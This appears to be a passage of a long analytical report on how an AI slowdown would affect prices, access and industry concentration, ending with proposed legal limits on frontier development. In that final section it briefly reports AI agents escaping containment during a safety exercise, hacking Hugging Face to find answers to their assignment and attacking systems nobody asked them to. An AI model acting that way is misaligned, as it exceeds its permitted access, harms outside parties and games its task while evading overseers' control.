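The paper multiplies the 81 by 2.8 for better algorithms. It concedes that this counts some progress twice, and the overlap could be large, since the fall in price at equal performance already reflects better training. Without the extra factor, the user catches up if the square of the yearly fall in price exceeds the yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute. With 14-fold growth, prices have to fall more than 3.7-fold a year.

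Suppose the user can afford a model a hundredth of the size of the best one. The paper's growth rates then imply these times until the user can afford the best model:

| The frontier's effective compute | Without the extra factor | With the extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 14-fold a year | 5.2 years | 3.3 years |
| Grows 3.92-fold a year, because spending has stopped growing | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
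| Stops growing | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |

A slowdown therefore cuts this user's wait for the best model by a third to a half or more. Unlike the fixed-budget developer, the user eventually closes the performance gap completely, because they can rent the best model once it costs no more than their budget.

The convergence that Gundlach and colleagues observed at fixed running costs supports this only weakly, because the data behind it cover models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, come from a test with a maximum score, and end in May 2025.

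The weakest assumption here is that prices would keep falling ninefold a year after the frontier had slowed. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms and from distilling strong new models into small ones, and progress in both could slow too. If only hardware improved, the price of a fixed frontier model would fall 1.4-fold a year, and the user would need 13.7 years to catch up. If spending at the frontier also kept growing, the user would never catch up, because the affordable model's equivalent compute would grow about twofold a year and the frontier's fivefold.

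### When better answers take longer

The fixed-budget model covers only single answers without extended reasoning. A user who can spend one cent per million tokens might be able to afford the best AI model but not to let it reason for long.

This matters more in a slowdown, because developers who can't get much more out of training have a reason to try longer reasoning instead. Even if inference compute can fully replace training compute, the cost shifts from developers, who pay for training once, to customers, who pay for inference with every answer. If developers used ten times as much inference per answer each year and the price per token fell ninefold, the best answer would get about 11 per cent more expensive each year.

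People disagree about how long such costs last. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a debate between Toby Ord and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer, so customers pay for the improvement every time they use the model. Denain replies that models have reached the same score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, with much less reasoning.

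Ord and Denain can both be right. A new ability may first appear in a model that reasons at great length, then become cheap as developers learn to get it with fewer tokens. The fall in cost between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna fits Denain's argument. But that fall is for a score that was already within reach in early 2025, while Ord's point applies to abilities the best models have only just gained.

Longer reasoning also has falling returns. Suppose a model tries a problem k times and something reliable, such as a proof checker, picks out a correct answer if there is one. Fogelson and colleagues give a formula that often fits the results:

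log(success rate) = a·k^b

Both a and b are negative constants. With illustrative values of −2 and −0.5, the chance of success is 14 per cent with one attempt, 82 per cent with 100, 98 per cent with 10,000 and 99.8 per cent with a million. A user with a hundredth of a rival's budget is therefore 16 percentage points behind when the rival can afford 10,000 attempts, but less than two points behind when the rival can afford a million.

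Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the gap has to close eventually. But Fogelson and colleagues also report sharply diminishing returns to inference on METR's measure of task length, which has no upper limit. So far, then, spending vastly more on one task seems to buy only a limited advantage. They leave open what happens when a rich user spends the money on more tasks instead, which could be worth much more.

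### What heavy use costs

OpenAI's researchers already spend their AI budget this way. Tunguz (2026) reports that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel in mid-August 2026. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000.

At $2,400 a day, 250 working days cost $600,000. Ten people working like this would spend $6 million a year on AI alone, more than most university departments and small companies can afford. OpenAI pays its own costs instead of list prices, so its researchers can work this way for less than its customers can.

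Such heavy use is very new. Tunguz writes that the median was $14 a day in late March. It had reached about $600 by late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes. Emberson fits a similar trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Willison's best guess is that the steep climb from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led OpenAI to spend more, presumably because researchers found more work worth handing over to it.

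In a slowdown, such jumps would come less often. If the amount of work stayed the same and prices fell ninefold a year, what costs $2,400 today would cost $267 after one year and $30 after two. Small groups could then afford to work as OpenAI's researchers do now. If progress keeps speeding up, as it is in December 2026, OpenAI's researchers will probably have moved on to something more expensive by then.

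### What could keep access expensive

When something gets cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox in its strongest form, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. OpenRouter reports that while the average price fell 84 per cent in 2026, customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens and spent 8.4 times as much. Not all of this growth is rebound, since the models also became much better at working as agents. OpenRouter adds that weekly spending has not kept pace with use since early October.

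Higher total spending doesn't make AI more expensive for any particular user as long as suppliers can add capacity, but at present they can't add it fast enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, even though Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

Memory can also be a bottleneck. A data centre needs it to hold a model's parameters and the stored text that makes agents affordable. On OpenRouter's figures, text costs nearly eight times as much to process if the seller hasn't stored it. A memory shortage would therefore especially raise the cost of long agent jobs, which reread the same material repeatedly.

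Whether the best AI would become cheaper depends on what causes the slowdown. In a compute slowdown, chips stay scarce, so customers with large budgets could outbid everyone else and the ninefold yearly fall in price would probably slow. Falling returns would have the opposite effect if they led developers to train less, because developers could use the spare chips to serve customers. A collapse in investment might make capacity cheaper still.

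Access to AI can become scarce without prices rising. Sacra's *Developers Migrating Back to OpenAI*, from June 2026, describes how Anthropic's popularity with programmers led to slower responses and tighter limits on use. A developer can also withhold a model it considers dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and most people then can't buy access at any price. Under a deliberate limit, published prices could fall while the strongest models stayed closed to the public.

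Some of today's low prices may not last either. The Chinese company Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo models by as much as 99 per cent in May, and state support has lowered Chinese laboratories' costs, according to Fortune (2026). Prices that depend on subsidies or thin margins could rise again if funding became scarce.

### Cheaper models and local machines

Users can avoid much of this expense through routing, which means using the best model only for the tasks that need it. In July, 财联社 reported that the search company Perplexity was building a system around the open model GLM-5.2, which would do more of the work and call on a stronger model only when necessary.

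Suppose the cheaper model costs a tenth as much and can handle 90 per cent of tasks. Trying it on everything costs 0.1 of the original bill, and passing the failures to the expensive model costs another 0.1, for a total saving of 80 per cent. This works only if the system can tell when the cheap model has failed. A weak model can also waste time. Gradient Flow's *Three New Models, One Signal About Where AI Spending Goes Next* mentions a task that took GLM-5.2 nearly an hour and a rival less than five minutes, and says extra debugging can quickly cancel the savings on tokens.

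Developers have nevertheless moved much of their work to cheap models. Open-weight models processed 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late November, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tested whether the leading models now offer more performance than most customers can use. In its data, which covered about six weeks of OpenRouter use in August and September, around 80 per cent of use went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 per cent to those at $5 or more. In October, The Information ran the headline *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*.

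The spending figures suggest that headline is too strong. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, which implies that their tokens cost about ten times as much on average as those of open models. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than the large companies in YipitData's figures. The evidence suggests that developers use the best models for a smaller share of their work but are still willing to pay a large premium for them.

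A slowdown would probably further reduce the share of tasks that a router has to pass on to the best models, because cheaper models would come closer to matching them.

Running a model locally avoids both rationing and changes in a supplier's prices, but the hardware is expensive. Gradient Flow puts it at $80,000 to $150,000 for GLM-5.2. At November's average price for agent use, $0.12 per million tokens, $100,000 would buy more than 800 billion tokens from a hosting company, and a local machine also needs electricity. Few users use that many tokens, so for most of them a strong local model makes sense only if they need privacy or guaranteed access.

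Jeff Morgan, Ollama's chief executive, told 财联社 that many businesses begin with a small model close to their own data and move to larger ones later. These businesses now risk buying hardware for a model that will look weak within a year. If progress slowed, the same machine could run a model close to the best available for much longer.

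## Would the AI industry become less concentrated?

Falling returns from scaling would probably let more companies sell models close to the best, because none could get far ahead by spending more. Concentration in chips and cloud computing would change much less. A business that runs an open model on its own machine no longer depends on a model developer, but its chips probably still come from Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI processors. A sudden collapse in investment, however, would probably leave fewer model developers, since the companies best able to survive it are already among the largest in the world.

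### Concentration at each layer

The industry has roughly four layers. Chip companies sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, whose models run inside applications such as chatbots and coding tools. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

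Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts most of these layers on this one scale, using figures available in July 2026:

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, by use on OpenRouter | 19% (largest company) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 57% (largest company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
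| AI processors | 86% (largest company) | at least 7,396 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

For AI processors, Akimitsu gives only one company's market share, 86%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all companies' shares, so it must be at least 86 squared, or 7,396. Akimitsu concludes that public debate about competition focuses on the least concentrated layer of the industry.

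That is right about chips but too reassuring about models. The index counts tokens on OpenRouter, most of which go to cheap open-weight models, while closed models still receive most of the spending. Older figures based on spending show much higher concentration. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and that Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, had another 30 per cent. Counting both as OpenAI's gives an HHI of at least 4,761. The market has changed a lot since then, but the comparison shows that measured concentration depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or dollars.

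Cloud computing is concentrated in a few companies, but their ranking can change. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, entered the top ten for the first time, so some model developers are also becoming cloud companies.

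Akimitsu's index doesn't cover applications, and a single figure for all of them would mean little, because a hospital's record system doesn't compete with a coding assistant. Entry is cheap because a developer can build an application without training a model. Korinek and Vipra note that within about a year, people had built more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT for particular uses, though few of these were serious businesses.

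### Why a bigger market may not attract more competitors

The number of companies in a market often doesn't keep rising as the market grows. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained this in terms of sunk costs, which a company has to pay before it can sell anything and can't recover if it leaves.

In some industries, technology largely determines the sunk cost. A company needs a factory of a certain size, and a second factory would not make the product better. As the market grows, more companies can afford to enter and the largest company's share can keep falling. In other industries, a company can attract customers by spending more up front, for example on advertising or research. A larger market makes it worth spending more, so the leaders do, and companies that can't keep up leave or serve customers who want something cheaper.

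Sutton later proved a general version of this result, which Ellickson (2000) sets out in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*. Let S be the size of the market in yearly sales. Suppose that a company that spends K times as much as any rival can always earn at least a fraction δ of S, before subtracting what it spent. If the largest company has a share s of the market, no company can have sunk more than sS without losing money. A newcomer could therefore outspend them all by a factor of K for at most KsS, and earn at least δS. That would be profitable unless:

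KsS ≥ δS, and so s ≥ δ/K

The minimum market share of the largest company does not depend on the size of the market. If a company that spends twice as much as everyone else always wins 30 per cent of the market, the largest company must have at least 15 per cent. If the higher spender wins only 4 per cent, the minimum falls to 2 per cent. This is only a lower limit, and an industry can be far more concentrated for other reasons.

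Ellickson tested the theory on American food shops, which compete in many separate cities that can be compared. Supermarkets attract customers with bigger stores and a wider choice of products, which cost a lot up front, while small grocery stores compete mainly on location. In the largest markets, the top four supermarket companies had at least 30 per cent of sales, and this minimum was similar in 1972 and 1998. For small grocery stores, the minimum fell below 10 per cent. As the theory predicts, the supermarket business stayed concentrated even in cities large enough to support many more companies.

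So far, a few large developers have dominated frontier AI, winning customers by spending more on training. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to keep a lead at the frontier without superior access to compute.

Falling returns would directly reduce δ, because outspending everyone else would win fewer customers. In a compute slowdown, extra compute would stay as useful as before, so δ would not directly change.

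Even if returns to scaling fall, the leading developers might compete by spending on something else. Sutton's 1991 book was largely about food and drink, where products change slowly but advertising keeps some markets concentrated. If training no longer set models apart, AI developers could spend the money on marketing, exclusive data or free subscriptions. The industry would stay as concentrated only if this spending won customers as effectively as better models do now, and there is no evidence yet that it would.

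### A market before and after a plateau

A developer will train a model only if it expects to earn the cost back. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) puts this as a condition: the margin on each unit of use, multiplied by total use over the model's life, has to be at least as large as the training cost. If several similar companies share a market, the number it can support is roughly:

number of companies = (customers' yearly spending × margin) ÷ yearly fixed cost per company

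The margin here is the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models. The fixed cost covers research, training and anything else that doesn't depend on the number of customers. With invented figures, the formula gives:

| Situation | Customers' yearly spending | Margin | Yearly fixed cost per company | Companies the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 billion | 40% | $10 billion | 4 |
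| The market doubles and the race continues | $200 billion | 40% | $20 billion | 4 |
| Progress then stops and good models become cheaper to build | $200 billion | 40% | $4 billion | 20 |
| The same, with a price war | $200 billion | 10% | $4 billion | 5 |
| The same, and disappointed customers spend half as much | $100 billion | 10% | $4 billion | 2 |

In the second row, the market doubles but can't support any more companies, because the leaders spend the extra revenue competing with each other. In the third row, the market can support 20 companies because they no longer have to pay for the next advance. The fall in cost is plausible, since at the rates in the convergence model, shared progress cuts the cost of training a model of fixed quality to a fifth in about 14 months.

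Price competition matters as much as the fall in cost. A plateau would probably push margins down, because customers can easily substitute one similar model for another. In a standard textbook model, where each new competitor lowers everyone's margin, the number of companies depends on the square root of market size divided by fixed cost. Cutting the fixed cost from $20 billion to $4 billion in the $200 billion market would then raise the number of companies from three to seven, rather than from four to 20. That is a substantial increase, but the market would still be far from open to everyone.

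Competition can also be strong among only a few companies. The five companies in the fourth row charge much less than the four in the second, even though their running costs are the same. Customers could therefore gain a lot from a plateau even if the industry remained concentrated.

### Rising costs against a growing market

Korinek and Vipra saw the same forces in the AI industry. They argued that the fast-growing cost of a frontier model reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly. But better models can also do more kinds of work, so the market grows too. In 2024, they said it was unclear whether the cost or the market would grow faster.

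A plateau would spare developers the cost of ever-larger models, but it would also end much of the growth that investors are paying for. In a November 2024 talk, Korinek warned that if scaling began to disappoint, the investment might no longer be justified and an "AI winter" could follow, according to Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*. The fifth row of the table describes such an outcome.

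The best evidence for the more hopeful rows of the table comes from 2023 and 2024, when rivals caught up with OpenAI even though its models kept improving. In September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra, and users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's in only about 55 per cent of comparisons. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, although few other newcomers could raise as much money as Elon Musk.

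So more competitors did enter the market when the leader's advantage shrank. But progress was still continuing, and investors funded much of that competition because they expected large profits later. If they had believed that progress was over, fewer of the 16 laboratories would have had the money to continue.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that models are already becoming commodities. It cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's first reasoning model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Such figures leave out most of the cost of developing the method. The argument also relies on a technical limit that the leading developers have since passed, so it better describes what might happen after a plateau than the state of the industry in 2026.

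Another part of Korinek and Vipra's analysis, the "intelligence feedback loop", is more relevant in December 2026, with progress speeding up. In this loop, the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster than its rivals can. If each step makes the next easier, the leader could pull away until nobody else could compete. Their main example in 2024 was that AI wrote a quarter of Google's new code. AI agents now do much more of the leading laboratories' research, so the loop has become a serious reason to expect more concentration if progress continues. Falling returns would weaken it, because a head start would matter less if the next model were only slightly better.

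### Advantages that would outlast a plateau

The leaders also have advantages that don't depend on having the best model, the most secure of which is control of chips. Nvidia had 92 per cent of the market for AI computing power in late 2024, with gross margins of 75 per cent, according to Markus' Academy. Akimitsu's figure of 86 per cent may not cover quite the same market, but it suggests that competitors have gained little from two years of intense effort. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own chips, which weakens Nvidia's position but gives the largest cloud companies another advantage over model developers who have to rent computing power.

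Expensive chips raise costs for everyone who trains a model. Akimitsu notes that when the price of an input rises, the cost of the product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If chips make up half the cost of training, a 20 per cent rise in chip prices makes training about 10 per cent more expensive. Falling returns to scaling would reduce demand for chips and give buyers more bargaining power, but they wouldn't create a competitor to TSMC or ASML.

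Cloud companies are also likely to keep their position, because data centres are expensive and would be just as useful for serving customers after a plateau. But these companies have less control over developers than it once seemed. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use the arrangement to "strangle" it. OpenAI has since also signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. A developer with many paying customers can evidently find another cloud company, though a small developer with a single supplier might not be able to.

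In November 2024, OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, even though its rivals had caught up. People were used to ChatGPT, and its rivals weren't different enough to make them switch. Microsoft had won its 30 per cent of spending by selling another company's models to businesses that already used Microsoft's software. A plateau would make this kind of advantage in distribution more important, since customers have less reason to change supplier when the alternatives are no better.

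Many programmers have switched between Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies' model quality and usage limits changed, and OpenRouter lets customers change models with little effort. Habit probably protects the makers of consumer chatbots and office software much more than it protects companies that sell models to developers.

A company that owns both a model and products built on it has a further advantage over competitors that buy access to its model. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models how such a company can give those competitors slower service or worse terms without ever pricing below cost. The paper assumes one dominant supplier, but three companies sold most of the model access that businesses bought in April 2026. An application developer that gets bad terms from one can switch to another or use an open-weight model. The risk of bad terms is greatest when one supplier's model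 is far better than the rest, so a plateau should reduce it.

User data is harder to judge. Each conversation can help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users and produces more data. Korinek and Vipra didn't consider this the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that user data can even favour companies that are behind, if each extra piece adds much less than the last. But feedback on whether an agent completed a long task may be worth more than ordinary conversations. Newcomers also can't collect as much from the public internet as the leaders once could. Korinek and Vipra report that 79 per cent of American news sites in one study were blocking OpenAI's data-collection software by 2024.

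Skilled staff would probably be the leading companies' least durable advantage. Researchers like to work where they can use the most compute, which currently draws them to those companies. The share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022. If extra compute became less useful, rich laboratories would lose some of their appeal. Mertens and colleagues also found that lasting differences between companies explained only 14 to 18 per cent of the variation in models' performance.

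These advantages would protect Google and Microsoft better than Anthropic. Google and Microsoft have their own cloud, chips and widely used products, while Anthropic depends more on having excellent models. OpenAI is in between, with a very popular chatbot but far less infrastructure of its own. A slow plateau could therefore bring in many new model developers and still shift power towards the older technology companies.

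### If investors suddenly stopped paying

The industry might not have time to adjust slowly. On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* warned that the financing of AI has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The Bank was describing a weakness in the financial system and did not forecast a crash. It also said that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly since July.

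Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This figure combines existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, so it measures what the companies might have to pay rather than their expected losses.

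In a simplified example of "circular" financing, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company records new sales, which help persuade lenders to finance more data centres. If other investors then abandon the developer, the cloud company loses a customer and much of its investment at once, and still has to repay the loans.

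The Bank counts Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). The first four have large profits from advertising, shopping or software that would continue if AI investment collapsed. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled in a year. These cloud sales could fall in a collapse, because part of that money comes from AI developers who are spending their investors' capital.

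Developers that depend on new capital would have to cover their costs from revenue. Suppose one has yearly revenue of $40 billion and spends $20 billion on running its models and $25 billion on research and training, so it loses $5 billion a year. Halving its spending on research and training would turn that loss into a profit of $7.5 billion, unless long-term contracts oblige it to pay for the chips anyway.

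If a developer loses its investors and stops training larger models, whether it can keep its customers depends on why the investors left. If returns to scaling were falling, its rivals would gain little by continuing to spend, so its older model would stay competitive. But investors can also panic while scaling still works. Google or Microsoft could then keep training larger models with profits from their other businesses, and the developer would fall behind. This kind of slowdown is probably the most likely to concentrate the industry, because most competitors would lose their funding while spending on larger models still gave an advantage.

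*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which the best closed models become a luxury product for the minority of customers who really need them, while cheap open models do everyday work. The leading companies can still make a profit, but not enough to justify data centres built on the assumption that everybody would pay luxury prices. The recent surge in the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter is consistent with this scenario, but the leading companies' strong revenue growth is not, at least while new models keep opening up new kinds of work.

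#### Who would buy the failures?

A collapse would probably lead to a wave of mergers. Similar deals took place on a smaller scale in 2024. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.AI. In each case, a large company with other income took over a small company's people and technology without formally buying the company. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing at the frontier was an important factor in all three deals.

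The most obvious buyers of a struggling frontier developer would be the companies that already own part of it and supply its chips. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia in OpenAI. Competition authorities might object to such a deal, but they are often more lenient when the business would otherwise close.

A merger between two companies in the same market raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. If the largest supplier on OpenRouter, with a 19 per cent share, bought one with 15 per cent, the index would rise by 570 to about 1,720, close to the level American authorities call highly concentrated. If a cloud company with no model business bought a developer, the index would not change in either market. But the industry would have one fewer independent company, and the new owner could favour its own models when chips were scarce. Standard measures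 could therefore leave out much of the concentration that followed a collapse.

### Would surplus data centres widen access?

When a data centre goes bankrupt, its creditors sell it for much less than it originally cost, so the new owner can charge lower rents. Suppose a processor and its share of the building cost $40,000, to be recovered over five years, and use $1,000 of electricity a year. Leaving aside staff and other running costs, the original owner has to charge about $9,000 a year to break even. Somebody who bought them for a tenth of the original price would need to charge only $1,800.

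Chips are now in short supply, but if the price of compute fell by 80 per cent, a university or small developer could run five times as many experiments. In the convergence model, that gain equals a little over a year of shared progress. It is useful but happens only once, and larger developers could rent the same cheap chips. Small developers would catch up only if the leaders' budgets fell by more than their own. Users would gain more reliably, because cheaper compute lowers the cost of running every open-weight model.

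Something similar happened after the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. American companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months when it was doubling about once a year. By 2002 most of the fibre lay unused, prices had collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom had gone bankrupt. A Singaporean company later bought control of Global Crossing for $250 million, a small fraction of what its network had cost. The cheap capacity helped make services such as online video possible.

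But ownership of the telecom networks became more concentrated. SBC, a regional telephone company with millions of household customers, bought AT&T in 2005. Verizon, another regional company, bought what was left of WorldCom soon afterwards. Companies with steady income from other businesses ended up owning the networks of companies that had depended on growth. If AI investment collapsed, access could likewise become cheaper while ownership became more concentrated.

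The comparison with fibre is limited because surplus AI chips would lose their value much sooner. Fibre stays usable for decades, and engineers can make an old cable carry far more traffic by replacing the equipment at its ends. An AI chip can't be improved in this way. If new chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip is worth at most about 36 per cent of its original price, and a five-year-old one about 19 per cent. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. A newcomer would therefore have only a few years to benefit from the surplus.

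Chips would hold their value for longer if hardware progress also slowed. If hardware improved 1.1-fold a year, a five-year-old chip could still be worth 62 per cent of its original price. The surplus of cheap chips would then last longer, but new hardware would help small developers less in later years.

The parts of a data centre most like fibre are its building and its grid connection. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to be connected, so a site that already has power would remain valuable after its chips were obsolete. A buyer would need money to fill the site with new chips, so in a collapse it would most likely be a company that could still pay for them out of its other profits.

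## Would limits set by law or agreement protect the largest companies?

A limit on AI development would protect the largest companies if it stopped everyone at once, or if complying cost so much that only they could afford it. If only the leaders had reached the limit, it would help their rivals catch up. Several people proposed limits in the autumn of 2026 because AI progress was speeding up, but none of the proposals binds the whole industry yet.

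### The proposals of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, because AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

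In the first step of Amodei's plan, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other developers. In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would take as long as they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei says that this pacing does not mean halting training.

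In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing in general. The essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers use pretraining loss to decide when to wait. Each would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. For scale, OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The limits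 would bind only the developers that adopted them, and Pachocki's essay includes no outside check on whether a company has kept its promise.

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan supports pacing but thinks basing a limit on loss has serious drawbacks. According to oaoage, he would also measure overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories as a check.

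The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, goes much further. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, apply it to every person and organisation. It has two main parts:

- A permanent ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.
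- A pause on advanced AI development lasts until a new federal regulator is running and has set up clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

Individuals who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The best models already outperform most people at many tasks, so the bill's effect on competition depends heavily on how the regulator reads the first definition. Under a broad reading, the leaders would lose their main products while developers of weaker models kept theirs. The ban would affect nobody yet if the reading were narrow, and the pause would matter more.

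### A leader and a follower

Suppose that a leader scores 100 on some index of capability and a follower scores 90. Both improve by ten points a year, six from better algorithms and four from a fourfold increase in training compute. The follower uses a sixteenth of the leader's compute, which explains eight of the ten points between them. Its methods are also slightly worse, which explains the other two. With these invented numbers, different rules have very different effects:

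| Rule | Leader and follower after one year | After two years | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 110 and 100 | 120 and 110 | 10 |
| No model may score above 105 | 105 and 100 | 105 and 105 | 0 |
| No training run may be larger than the leader's is today | 106 and 100 | 112 and 110 | 2 |
| Nobody may improve by more than five points a year | 105 and 95 | 110 and 100 | 10 |
| Nobody may train advanced models | 100 and 90 | 100 and 90 | 10 |
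| Every developer needs a licence, which costs the follower a fifth of its progress | 110 and 98 | 120 and 106 | 14 |

A cap on capability stops the leader after six months, while the follower keeps improving and reaches the cap a year after the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes this kind of limit when it defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. Whether the follower then stays level with the leader depends on how the cap is lifted. If each company can continue once its own monitoring is good enough, as Pachocki suggests, the leader will probably go first, because it has had a year longer to work on monitoring and may have more safety researchers.

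Under a cap on the size of training runs, the leader improves only through better algorithms, while the follower also increases its compute until it reaches the cap after two years. The remaining two-point gap comes from the leader's better algorithms. This gap could grow again, because the leader can use its spare chips to look for further improvements to them.

A cap on the total stock of compute would instead protect the largest companies, and would do so more than the other limits on compute. Another bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction or upgrading of new AI data centre projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies with large data centres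 would keep them, while a newcomer would have to rent space in an existing one, probably at a higher price.

A limit on the rate of progress also keeps the follower in second place if it applies equally to every company. In the example, the gap stays at ten points, and the follower needs two years instead of one to reach the leader's present level. Amodei's second step is a limit of this kind, so it could preserve the present ranking almost as well as a halt unless it were stricter for companies at the frontier.

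A halt to all advanced training keeps companies in their current positions, and would probably protect the leaders better than a natural plateau would. When progress stops for technical reasons, good models become cheaper to build and new companies can enter the market. During a halt, training still gets cheaper in principle, but nobody is allowed to use the savings to build a competing model. The leader can keep selling the best product without paying to develop the next advance.

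The exception is a follower that the rule doesn't cover. If "advanced" meant a score above 95, a follower at 90 could still climb to 95. Developers in countries outside the agreement could catch up completely, which is one reason Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls.

#### Models that outsiders can't see

These comparisons assume that each company's position is known, but the leaders have models they have not released. According to 机器之心, the latest of the three unreleased models in Anthropic's charts, from November, scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Suppose the leader in the example had an unreleased model that scored 108 when a halt began. If the rule covered only training, the leader could release that model during the halt and increase its lead from 10 points to 18. A halt would therefore have to cover release as well, as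 the ban on superintelligence does, and the regulator would need to know what each company had already built.

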